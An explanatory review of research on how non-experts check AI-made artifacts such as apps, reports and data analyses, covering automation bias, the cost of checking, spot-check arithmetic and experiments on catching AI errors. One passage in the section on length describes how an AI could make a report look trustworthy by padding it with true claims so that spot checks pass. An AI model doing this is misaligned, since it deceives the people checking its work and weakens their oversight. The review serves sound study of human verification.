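# How well non-experts can check complex AI outputs, and why they over-rely on them

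## What checking an AI output means and when reliance becomes over-reliance

AI systems now give people finished work they could not have made themselves, such as programs, data analyses, designs and long reports with citations. People have to decide whether to use this work, often with no training in the field. Psychologists, interface researchers and AI safety researchers study how well people make that decision and why they accept work that is wrong.

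Suppose a shop owner who cannot program asks an AI to add a promotional-code box to the shop's web app. The owner types in a valid code and clicks "Apply", and the page displays "Discount applied!", but the total doesn't change. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to motivate a checking tool. The faulty code printed in the paper reads the cart total from the browser's storage, multiplies it by 0.8 and displays the success message, but never saves or displays the new total.

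The web app is an artifact, a finished product that an AI makes for use outside the chat. The owner is a non-expert, someone without the training to produce the artifact or judge its technical content unaided, though they may be an expert on fabrics or wine. Verification means finding out whether the output is correct and does what the owner asked, by inspecting it, testing it or comparing it with sources. The missing line is a silent defect, an error that produces no visible sign of failure, so the artifact seems to work. A careful owner could still notice the old total, but the page shows no error, and someone who has just read a success message has little reason to look further.

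AI systems easily produce silent defects. Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial app builder, each make four small web apps and then change them in scripted stages. They compared the results by hand with expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and with every system. In all three systems' image galleries, clicking a thumbnail opened a different picture. Twelve apps are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and none of these systems was the strongest available by late 2026.

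### Three questions a checker may ask

Someone who checks an AI output may want to know whether each statement in it is true, whether its parts work together, or whether it is what they wanted. Non-experts can answer some of these questions much better than others.

The owner can refute the statement "Discount applied!" by looking at the total, but most statements are harder to check. If the AI adds that the app stores customers' passwords safely, the owner has nothing to look at. A non-expert reading a research report can open a cited source and see whether it contains the claim, but needs knowledge of the field to judge whether the source is right.

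A non-expert can sometimes find out whether the parts of an app work together by using it. Of the 23 failures, 11 involved a missing or wrong link between a user's action and its intended result. Vir and colleagues observe that such links are hard to reason about from fragments of code but visible to the user. However, the user has to know which actions to try. All three systems' galleries stored favourites by position instead of by picture, so the favourites looked right until someone reloaded the page. In a scheduling app, the rule that a speaker could take only one slot disappeared after a later request to allow several speakers per slot. To notice that, the user has to retest a rule that worked earlier.

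The owner knows more than any engineer about what they wanted the app to do. For example, nobody can tell from the code whether the discount should cover limited-edition goods. A test needs a right answer to compare with, and somebody has to supply it. Software researchers call this the oracle problem. Some automatic tools write tests from what the code currently does, so they could easily treat the broken discount as correct. The owner can contribute a specification, a statement of what the artifact must do that is precise enough to check the artifact against. That assumes the owner has decided what the app should do, and people often decide this only when they see the app do it wrong.

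### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Trusting an AI is different from relying on it, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure how much people check. Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the expectation that a system will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Trust affects reliance, but so do time, workload, effort and people's confidence in their own ability. An owner who distrusts the AI may still publish the app because the sale starts in the morning, while one who trusts it may test the discount anyway because a mistake would be expensive.

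Over-reliance is a behaviour too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. Inappropriate delegation here means giving the AI a job it cannot do reliably. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting or redoing output that is correct. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, arranges the possibilities in a two-by-two grid. To see how the grid works, suppose a user receives 100 outputs, 80 of them correct.

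| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 76 | 4 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Output is wrong | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 | 20 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user identifies as wrong, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the user identifies as wrong, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the user judges correctly, here 82 of 100 (76 correct outputs accepted and 6 wrong ones caught), or 82%.

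The first user's 82% accuracy is only two points better than accepting everything unread, and 14 of the 20 wrong outputs still got through. A more suspicious user who accepts 64 of the 80 right outputs and 2 of the 20 wrong ones is also 82% accurate, but has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 20%. If using a wrong output does ten times the damage of discarding a right one, the first user's mistakes do 144 units of damage and the suspicious user's do 36.

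Accuracy also mixes up the person with the model. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

If the first user switches to a model that is right 95 times in 100 and keeps the same checking habits, accuracy rises from 82% to about 92%, but the user still misses 70% of the errors. Accepting every output would now be 95% accurate, so checking looks like a waste of effort if accuracy is the only measure. It may be a waste when errors do little harm. When a single error could do serious harm, the share of errors the user catches is a more useful measure.

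Passi and colleagues cite a reasonable objection to counting this way from the researchers Fok and Weld. Suppose a person gets some kind of question right 60% of the time and an AI gets it right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI in one of the rare cases where it is wrong. Under the grid, this counts as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would judge the strategy instead of the outcome, and following the AI was plainly the better strategy. They are right that the person isn't to blame. But someone who wants to know how many errors reach customers or patients has to count outcomes, however sensible each acceptance was. Judging the strategy also requires knowing how good the AI is at this kind of task, which a non-expert with one unfamiliar output usually doesn't know.

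Long outputs are harder to place in the grid because they are seldom entirely right or entirely wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the standard measures come from studies in which an AI recommends a single label and a person accepts or rejects it. A reader of a long report may accept the argument but doubt one figure, so researchers have to say what they are counting. If an app has five defects and the user finds one, the catch rate is 20% per defect but 100% per app, since the user has correctly identified the app as faulty.

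### Older research on automation

Engineers met most of these problems in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching for no more than about half an hour when little happened on the display. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglect of it. They blamed disuse largely on false alarms. Lee and See give a case of each. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators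 in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment much like the 100-output example. Eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. It gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the instruments never did.

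Students with the aid handled more events correctly overall, an average of 88.67 against 83.68 without it. But on the six events with no prompt, they missed an average of 2.44, while students without an aid missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka's group calls this tendency automation bias. The unprompted events resemble omissions in AI outputs, where something is missing but nothing on the page is false.

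The experiment is useful because the students followed the aid into most of its errors even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. They had the knowledge to catch the errors, since the correct readings were on the same screen, but they were busy with a tracking task and had only seconds to respond. The shop owner, by contrast, has all evening to check the code but cannot read it.

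People can accept the same output for different reasons, and Alberdi (2009) argued that the word "over-reliance" can hide this. Organisations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason people miss errors. It is safest to use the word to describe what happened, without implying a cause.

### What people now delegate

The work people hand over has grown since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the latest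 models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. METR built its earlier software tasks so that a program could score the result, but someone who receives a week's worth of work from an AI rarely has such a program.

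Ordinary users mostly ask for less. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, sorted conversations from its chat and Cowork products by what they produced. It found that 93% produced an "artifact", under a wider definition that includes explanations given in the chat. About a third of conversations produced written deliverables such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth produced apps, scripts and other technical work. Among work conversations, those about building apps used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the median one. Users also left the most decisions to the AI when making apps, websites, games and presentations. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced a blog post or article contained a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork. These figures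 cover only one company's users, but the shop owner's app is the kind of work in which the AI makes many of the choices, and people may not think to check choices they didn't know were being made.

### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how well people check such work:

- Theory explains why checking might fail and in which direction, but it cannot say how often.
- Experiments with known errors allow a true catch rate, though participants usually have little at stake and many of the AI models are now out of date.
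- Rating data record millions of choices between AI answers, and they show what people preferred, which may have little to do with what was correct.
- Surveys capture what people say they check, and usage records capture what they do inside the product, so a test that someone runs after closing the chat appears in no log.
- Documented failures have real consequences and real professionals in them, but nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed or how many outputs were fine.
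- Trials of verification aids (anything added to an output or interface to help a person check it) compare people with and without help, and they can mislead when an aid raises the catch rate only by making people reject more of everything.

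## Why long outputs are costly to check

People who receive an AI's work have to decide how much time to spend checking it. A simple rule describes when a check is worth making:

chance of an error × loss if nobody notices × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

Suppose an AI writes a program that works out the sales tax on the shop owner's orders. Say there is a 20% chance of a serious error, which would cost the owner $2,000. The owner could pay a programmer who knows the tax rules to read the code, read it alone, or run three old orders through the program and compare the results with the receipts. With invented figures, the three checks look like this:

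| Check | Chance of finding the error | Average saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer reads the code | 80% | $320 | $50 |
| Owner reads the code | 5% | $20 | $90 |
| Owner compares three old orders | 50% | $200 | $10 |

The programmer's check costs $50 and saves 0.2 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $320 on average, so it is well worth doing. The owner would spend three hours on the same code and almost certainly see nothing wrong, so skipping that check is reasonable, even though the error is just as likely and just as expensive. Reading the code would make sense for the owner only if an error cost more than $9,000, whereas hiring the programmer makes sense once an error costs more than about $310. Pointing out the old receipts would help the owner more than advice to be careful, which won't help much if the owner's chance of catching an error stays at 5%.

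Finding an error is also worth less to someone who can't fix it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. In slightly simplified notation, the net gain from a checking effort *s* is

(1 − *a*) × (*Vw* − *R*) × *φ*(*s*) − *C*(*s*)

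Here *a* is the AI's chance of being right, *V* is how much more success is worth to the worker than failure, *w* is the worker's own chance of doing the task right, and *R* is the cost of redoing it. *φ*(*s*) is the chance that checking with effort *s* finds an error, and *C*(*s*) is the cost of that effort. A non-expert's *w* is close to zero, so no amount of checking is worthwhile unless they can send the work back or get help.

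The workers in this model weigh what they themselves stand to gain and lose, so their choices don't come from laziness or too much trust. But an employer usually loses more from a failure than the worker does, so a choice that suits the worker can harm the employer. A better AI can make this worse by leading people who check badly to stop doing the task by hand. An experiment by Dell'Acqua, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), fits this prediction. Recruiters with a good AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

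Huang and colleagues also apply their formulas to one clinician's diagnoses. The clinician alone matched the expert labels in 17 of 38 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. Using the AI took the clinician about a third less time than working alone. Under the formulas' assumptions, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Differences of one to three cases are too small to prove anything, but they illustrate how someone with training could save time and lose accuracy.

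The rule at the start leaves out false alarms, which matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items. If 20% of items are wrong, about two-thirds of its flags are right, but if 2% are wrong, only about one flag in seven is right. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of automatic citation checkers, concludes for this reason that checking references with a language model is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, such as when errors are common or a person reviews the flags.

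Checking too much is also a mistake. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) studied how AI models, rather than people, decide when to test a collaborator. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 units and saved 0.046 units on average, yet six of the seven models ran it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of 74 scenarios.

### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the cost-benefit account in five online studies with 731 participants. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn across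 the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

Participants who saw no route accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Drawing the route made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in hard ones, presumably because following a line is far quicker than searching a 50 by 50 grid. When the researchers instead wrote the route out as directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted more wrong answers than with the drawn line, and about as many as with no route. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

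In a study of 114 people solving hard mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The drawn route had a larger estimated effect than the higher pay. People seem to weigh effort against reward, and making the check easier may help more than raising the reward.

However, mazes suit this theory unusually well, because each has one right answer and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Few explanations of AI outputs are so easy to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do by hand.

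Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon and professor, with suggestions from a simple classifier. About half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions on harder biographies. The highlights reduced over-reliance on easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose and vanished for the hardest.

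The two results are compatible because the tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but a route drawn through it is easy to check. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but the reader doesn't know the answer, and seeing which words influenced the classifier doesn't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in this position "lack a reference" to check the AI against. A long report in an unfamiliar field can be hard in both ways.

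The evidence from the biographies is weaker than the paper's title implies. It rests on 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong. The highlights' effect on agreement with wrong suggestions varied significantly with difficulty, but their effect on accuracy did not. Wrong suggestions also misled people on the easiest biographies, with or without highlights.

### The arithmetic of length

Suppose a report has 60 citations, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and such a report would contain three wrong citations on average. A reader who spends five minutes on each citation needs five hours to check them all.

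Most readers would check a few citations instead. Ten checks take 50 minutes and have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one error. If all ten citations are right, the chance that the other 50 are too is only about 8%. But if half the citations in a report were wrong, ten checks would find an error 99.9% of the time. A spot check can therefore show that a report isn't mostly invented, but not that the one figure the reader needs is right.

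Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much confidence a clean spot check adds as a report grows. They assume that half of all reports are entirely right, that the rest contain two false claims each, and that a reader checks five claims at random without misjudging any. If the report has 10 claims and all five pass, the chance that the whole report is right rises from 50% to 82%. If it has 80 claims, the chance rises only to 53%, because a faulty report passes the check 88% of the time. To reach 80% confidence, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80.

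An AI can therefore make a report look safer by padding it with true statements. More reports then pass the check, and passing becomes weaker evidence that a report is safe. The effect is much weaker if the number of errors grows with the length of the report. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern by simulation, using claims from fact-checking datasets, so their results describe a perfect checker, not a real reader.

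They do not address correlated errors, which can change the result a great deal. In an extreme case, the AI invents every citation in 5% of reports and none in the others. The average error rate is still 5%, but 95% of reports are entirely right, and checking one citation in a report is enough to identify a bad one.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the 60 citations are divided into six sections of ten, and each section has a 10% chance of being bad, perhaps because the AI misunderstood a topic. In a bad section, each citation has a 50% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is again 5%, but about 53% of reports are now entirely right. Ten checks spread over the six sections find an error about 34% of the time, compared with only 10% for ten checks in one section, so checking only the introduction is a poor choice. Clustering also makes each discovery more useful, because a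 reader who finds a wrong citation knows which section to check in full.

Some advice on spot checks already takes the source of errors into account. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to check every reference that a model generates from memory, but only a 25% sample, spread across categories, when a tool extracts data from papers it has retrieved. Checking a sample is sensible if the extraction tool makes few errors and no single error matters much. But if a table of 60 entries contains one error, checking 15 of them would miss it 75% of the time.

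Checking is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes how paywalls, expensive mobile data, unreliable connections and a shortage of local reference works slow checking for people in poorer regions. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) notes that each new reader of a scientific work has to repeat the effort of reconstructing its argument to check it.

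Automation helps, but checking can still cost far more than writing. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to fact-check, the cheapest models produced an article for about a tenth of a cent. Fact-checking it with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents, and across all models web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this gap will widen, because computing gets cheaper while checking still depends on scarce experts and on waiting to see how things turn out. It predicts that organisations will respond by using more unchecked work rather than slowing down.

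### Parts that have to fit together

A design can be wrong even when each of its parts is right. Suppose an AI designs a 12-part solar power system for a cabin. The battery supplies 48 volts, but the inverter accepts 24. Both are good products with accurate descriptions, so someone who looks them up one at a time will find nothing wrong.

A design with 12 parts has 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs of parts, and any pair may conflict. If each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, about 89% of designs have no faulty part. If each pair also has an independent 1% chance of conflict, only about 52% of designs have no conflict. A design with 24 parts has 276 pairs. Some conflicts involve more than two parts. For example, three appliances may overload a circuit only when all of them are running.

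In a real design, the parts in most pairs don't have to match. An engineer knows that the battery must match the inverter but not the roof brackets, and so may need to check only a dozen of the 66 pairs. A non-expert often can't tell which pairs those are. Switching on the whole system tests many pairs at once, but only under that day's conditions and only after someone has bought the parts.

### When checking is easier than producing

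Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take a minute to verify. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare a route through a maze with what computer scientists call a certificate, extra information that lets someone confirm an answer without solving the problem. They argue that an AI's explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the answer in this way. They reviewed 29 results from earlier studies and judged that the explanation did so in five. In those five, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. They could not credit the explanation with such a gain in any of the other 24. They already knew the results when they classified the studies, so the neat split deserves some caution.

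Even a certificate may cover only part of the question. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a proposed route that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit isn't enough, because the checker needs the shortest route to each. Similarly, a working link to a cheap supplier shows that the price is real, but not that it is the lowest available.

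Apps with buttons and screens are often easier to check than to build, because users can see what they do. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) gives this as one reason why people can build such apps by describing them to an AI, without ever reading the code. But users can check only the behaviour they see. An app with ten on-off settings has 1,024 possible combinations, and someone who tries it for an evening will see a few dozen. Users could miss the fault in the image galleries for the same reason, since the favourites stayed in the right place until someone reloaded the page.

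Omissions are even harder to catch. A contract without a termination clause reads as smoothly as one that has it, and checking every sentence won't reveal that it's missing. The reader needs to know what a complete contract contains, either from experience or from a checklist.

The oracle problem, the lack of a right answer to compare with, affects even visible outputs. The shop owner can see that the program charges $4.37 in tax on a basket but may not know whether that is correct. Software testers partly make up for this by working out a few cases by hand, comparing the program with an independent one, or testing relations that must hold whatever the right answer is. For example, changing the order of the items shouldn't change the tax. A non-expert can run that test, but a program with last year's tax rate will pass it. A second AI may offer a comparison, but it could easily have learned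 the same outdated rate.

Some claims in an output can take much more effort to check than others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to pressure, treats this effort as a property of each claim instead of the whole task. In a logic puzzle, one clue may be enough to refute the claim that the Dane owns the dog, while another claim can be refuted only by combining several clues.

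Breaking a large claim into small ones can help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves that, with a fixed amount of effort, several local checks can meet a standard of reliability that a single check of the whole claim does not. Each local check has to be easy enough to make up for the smaller effort that goes into it. The checks also have to cover the connections as well as the parts, as the example of the cabin's battery and inverter shows.

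### When accepting unchecked work is reasonable

If an AI is more accurate than the person checking it, the person may add more errors than they remove. Suppose the earlier user, who rejects 30% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, writes replacements that are right 60% of the time. If the AI is right 80 times in 100, the user rejects six wrong outputs and four right ones. Six of the ten replacements are right, so accuracy rises to 82%. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, the user rejects an average of 1.5 wrong outputs and 4.75 right ones, and accuracy falls to 94%.

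Overruling the AI helps only if the user's replacements are right more often than the outputs they replace. Replacements that are right 60% of the time improve on the weaker AI's rejected outputs, of which 40% were right. But 76% of the better AI's rejected outputs were right, so the user would have done better to accept them.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%.

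A perfectly rational person working with an AI would never make its answers less accurate, because they would give their own opinion only the weight it deserved. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows how real people might do so by counting the same evidence twice. For example, someone reads an article about a symptom and then asks an AI, which draws on the same article. The AI's agreement feels like confirmation but adds no new evidence. If the overlap is large enough, a stronger AI can make the person and AI together less accurate, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, leaving the decision to the AI eventually becomes the best option.

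But the AI's greater accuracy isn't enough to justify this. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered just over a third of the quiz questions correctly on their own. With two AIs to consult, their teams reached 81.7%. An AI picked at random got a little over half right, and even perfectly choosing which AI to follow on each question would have scored only about 75%. People could often recognise a right answer they couldn't produce themselves, particularly since they had two suggestions to compare.

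The case for accepting an AI's work unchecked is therefore strongest when the AI is known to be more accurate than the person on this kind of task, the person has no useful information that the AI lacks, and the person can't tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Those conditions may hold for a patient tempted to overrule a well-tested system for reading scans. They hold less well for unusual cases, where a good average record is weak evidence of accuracy. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings and found that experts with an AI rarely beat the AI alone on individual events. It still recommends keeping people involved, partly because they cope better with cases unlike those the AI learned from.

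The conditions also don't hold for anything that depends on what the user wants, such as which goods the shop owner's discount should cover. The owner can benefit from checking the AI's work without replacing it. If an old receipt doesn't match the tax program's result, the owner can ask the AI to explain the difference or pay the programmer $50 to look. Neither step requires the owner to be better at tax than the AI.

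Finally, the argument assumes that the person who skips the check bears the loss. But if the owner saves hours by not checking the program and it charges too much tax, the customers lose money.

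## Experiments on finding errors in answers, data analyses and code

To measure how often people catch an AI's errors, researchers need outputs whose errors they already know. They may pick questions that a model gets wrong, instruct a model to give wrong answers, collect a model's real mistakes and confirm them by hand, or break working code on purpose. They then give the outputs to participants and count how many errors the participants find.

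Counting the errors people caught gives a catch rate. Measuring false alarms, where people call a correct output wrong, also requires correct outputs, and several of these experiments had few or none. In those experiments, someone who called every output wrong would have got a perfect score.

### Short answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Each person got six questions and could decline to answer any of them. Some people could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

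In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. One experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

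Some people must have given the AI's wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly themselves, because they got fewer questions right than before. Answering questions they would otherwise have left blank could not have reduced the number they got right.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. At those rates, answering makes money on average only if you are more than 50% sure. When the researchers repeated the rule before every question, people with the AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41%. On those averages, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and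 someone without it about 3 cents. The results were much the same in another experiment, which displayed the AI's answer automatically.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following such bad advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants presumably didn't know how bad it was. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film questions right has a decent reason to believe it, which is why Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. Stronger models also did much better. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a confident wrong answer, but not how often they will get one. They also don't show whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually right, though a better AI would be unlikely to give them more reason to decline.

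The film questions gave participants nothing on the screen to check an answer against. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that anyone can check with a pencil. They adapted seven items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

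Participants could consult GPT-4o while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those it was set to get wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their catch rate was about 20% and their false alarm rate about 7%.

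Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer instead of working one out. The term may be too strong for some cases. The AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the AI agree would count as having surrendered. People also chose when to consult the AI, and may have done so mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve.

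Neither problem affects the fall from 45.8% to 31.5%, because access to the AI and the puzzles it got wrong were both randomized. But that figure understates the harm to people who asked the AI, since it includes cases where people left the chat closed. If the AI made no difference in those cases, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when people opened the chat.

People with the AI were also more confident than those without it (77% vs. 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not drop significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers from it.

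In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles but followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%). In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also rejected less of the right advice (7.8% compared with 12.4%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

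Shaw and Nave gave the same participants both money and feedback, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues found smaller effects from money alone, which suggests the feedback mattered, although the tasks were very different. Outside a laboratory, people rarely learn within seconds whether an AI's answer was right.

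People who reject a wrong AI answer can still fail to find the right one. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

### Data analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people on tasks closer to the work they now give to an AI. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who used marketing data at work but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote and ran code for eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a made-up TV company. The participants read a plain-English account of each analysis and never saw the code. The researchers corrected the accounts where necessary to match what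 the code did.

Virk and Liu tried hard to make participants suspicious of the AI. They put a highlighted note beside every task warning that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to describe the AI's method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, they didn't find any of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could lead to a bad business decision. One analysis was meant to find the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales. It covered only values already in the data, and nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had. Another analysis, meant to explain sudden peaks in sales, left out holidays. Most participants didn't notice, although marketing people plan their year around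 holidays.

Other flaws made a result hard to use. In one task, the AI chose between two ways of predicting sales and reported that the better one had a "mean squared error" of about 134 million. The square root is about 11,600, which is roughly how far a typical prediction was from the true sales figure. That error would be large if the company usually sold 20,000 units and small if it sold two million, but the AI's account didn't compare it with usual sales. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A marketing associate who read the same analysis saw no obvious deficiencies and thought that comparing two models was productive.

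Participants overlooked omissions more often than explicit mistakes. The first task asked the AI to add new variables that might help to predict sales, and no participant named any that it should have added. As with the missing termination clause, only someone who knows what a complete version contains can notice these gaps, and the participants couldn't have done such an analysis themselves. But they knew about the holidays and still missed them. Virk and Liu suggest that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical context. Someone working hard to follow an explanation of correlations may not stop to ask what happens to sales in December.

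Participants also objected to things the AI had done correctly. A real estate manager said it should have used more of the data to test its model than to build it, the reverse of normal practice. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the study couldn't measure how often people find fault with a flawless one.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu tested whether a clearer layout would help. Eighteen new professionals each judged four analyses written as separate steps and four that also listed two alternatives to each step. The layout made a large difference to only one flaw, in which the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Spotting this takes no statistics, yet only 5 of the 10 people who read ordinary paragraphs had found it. With separate steps, 8 of 9 found it, and with alternatives added, 4 of 9 did.

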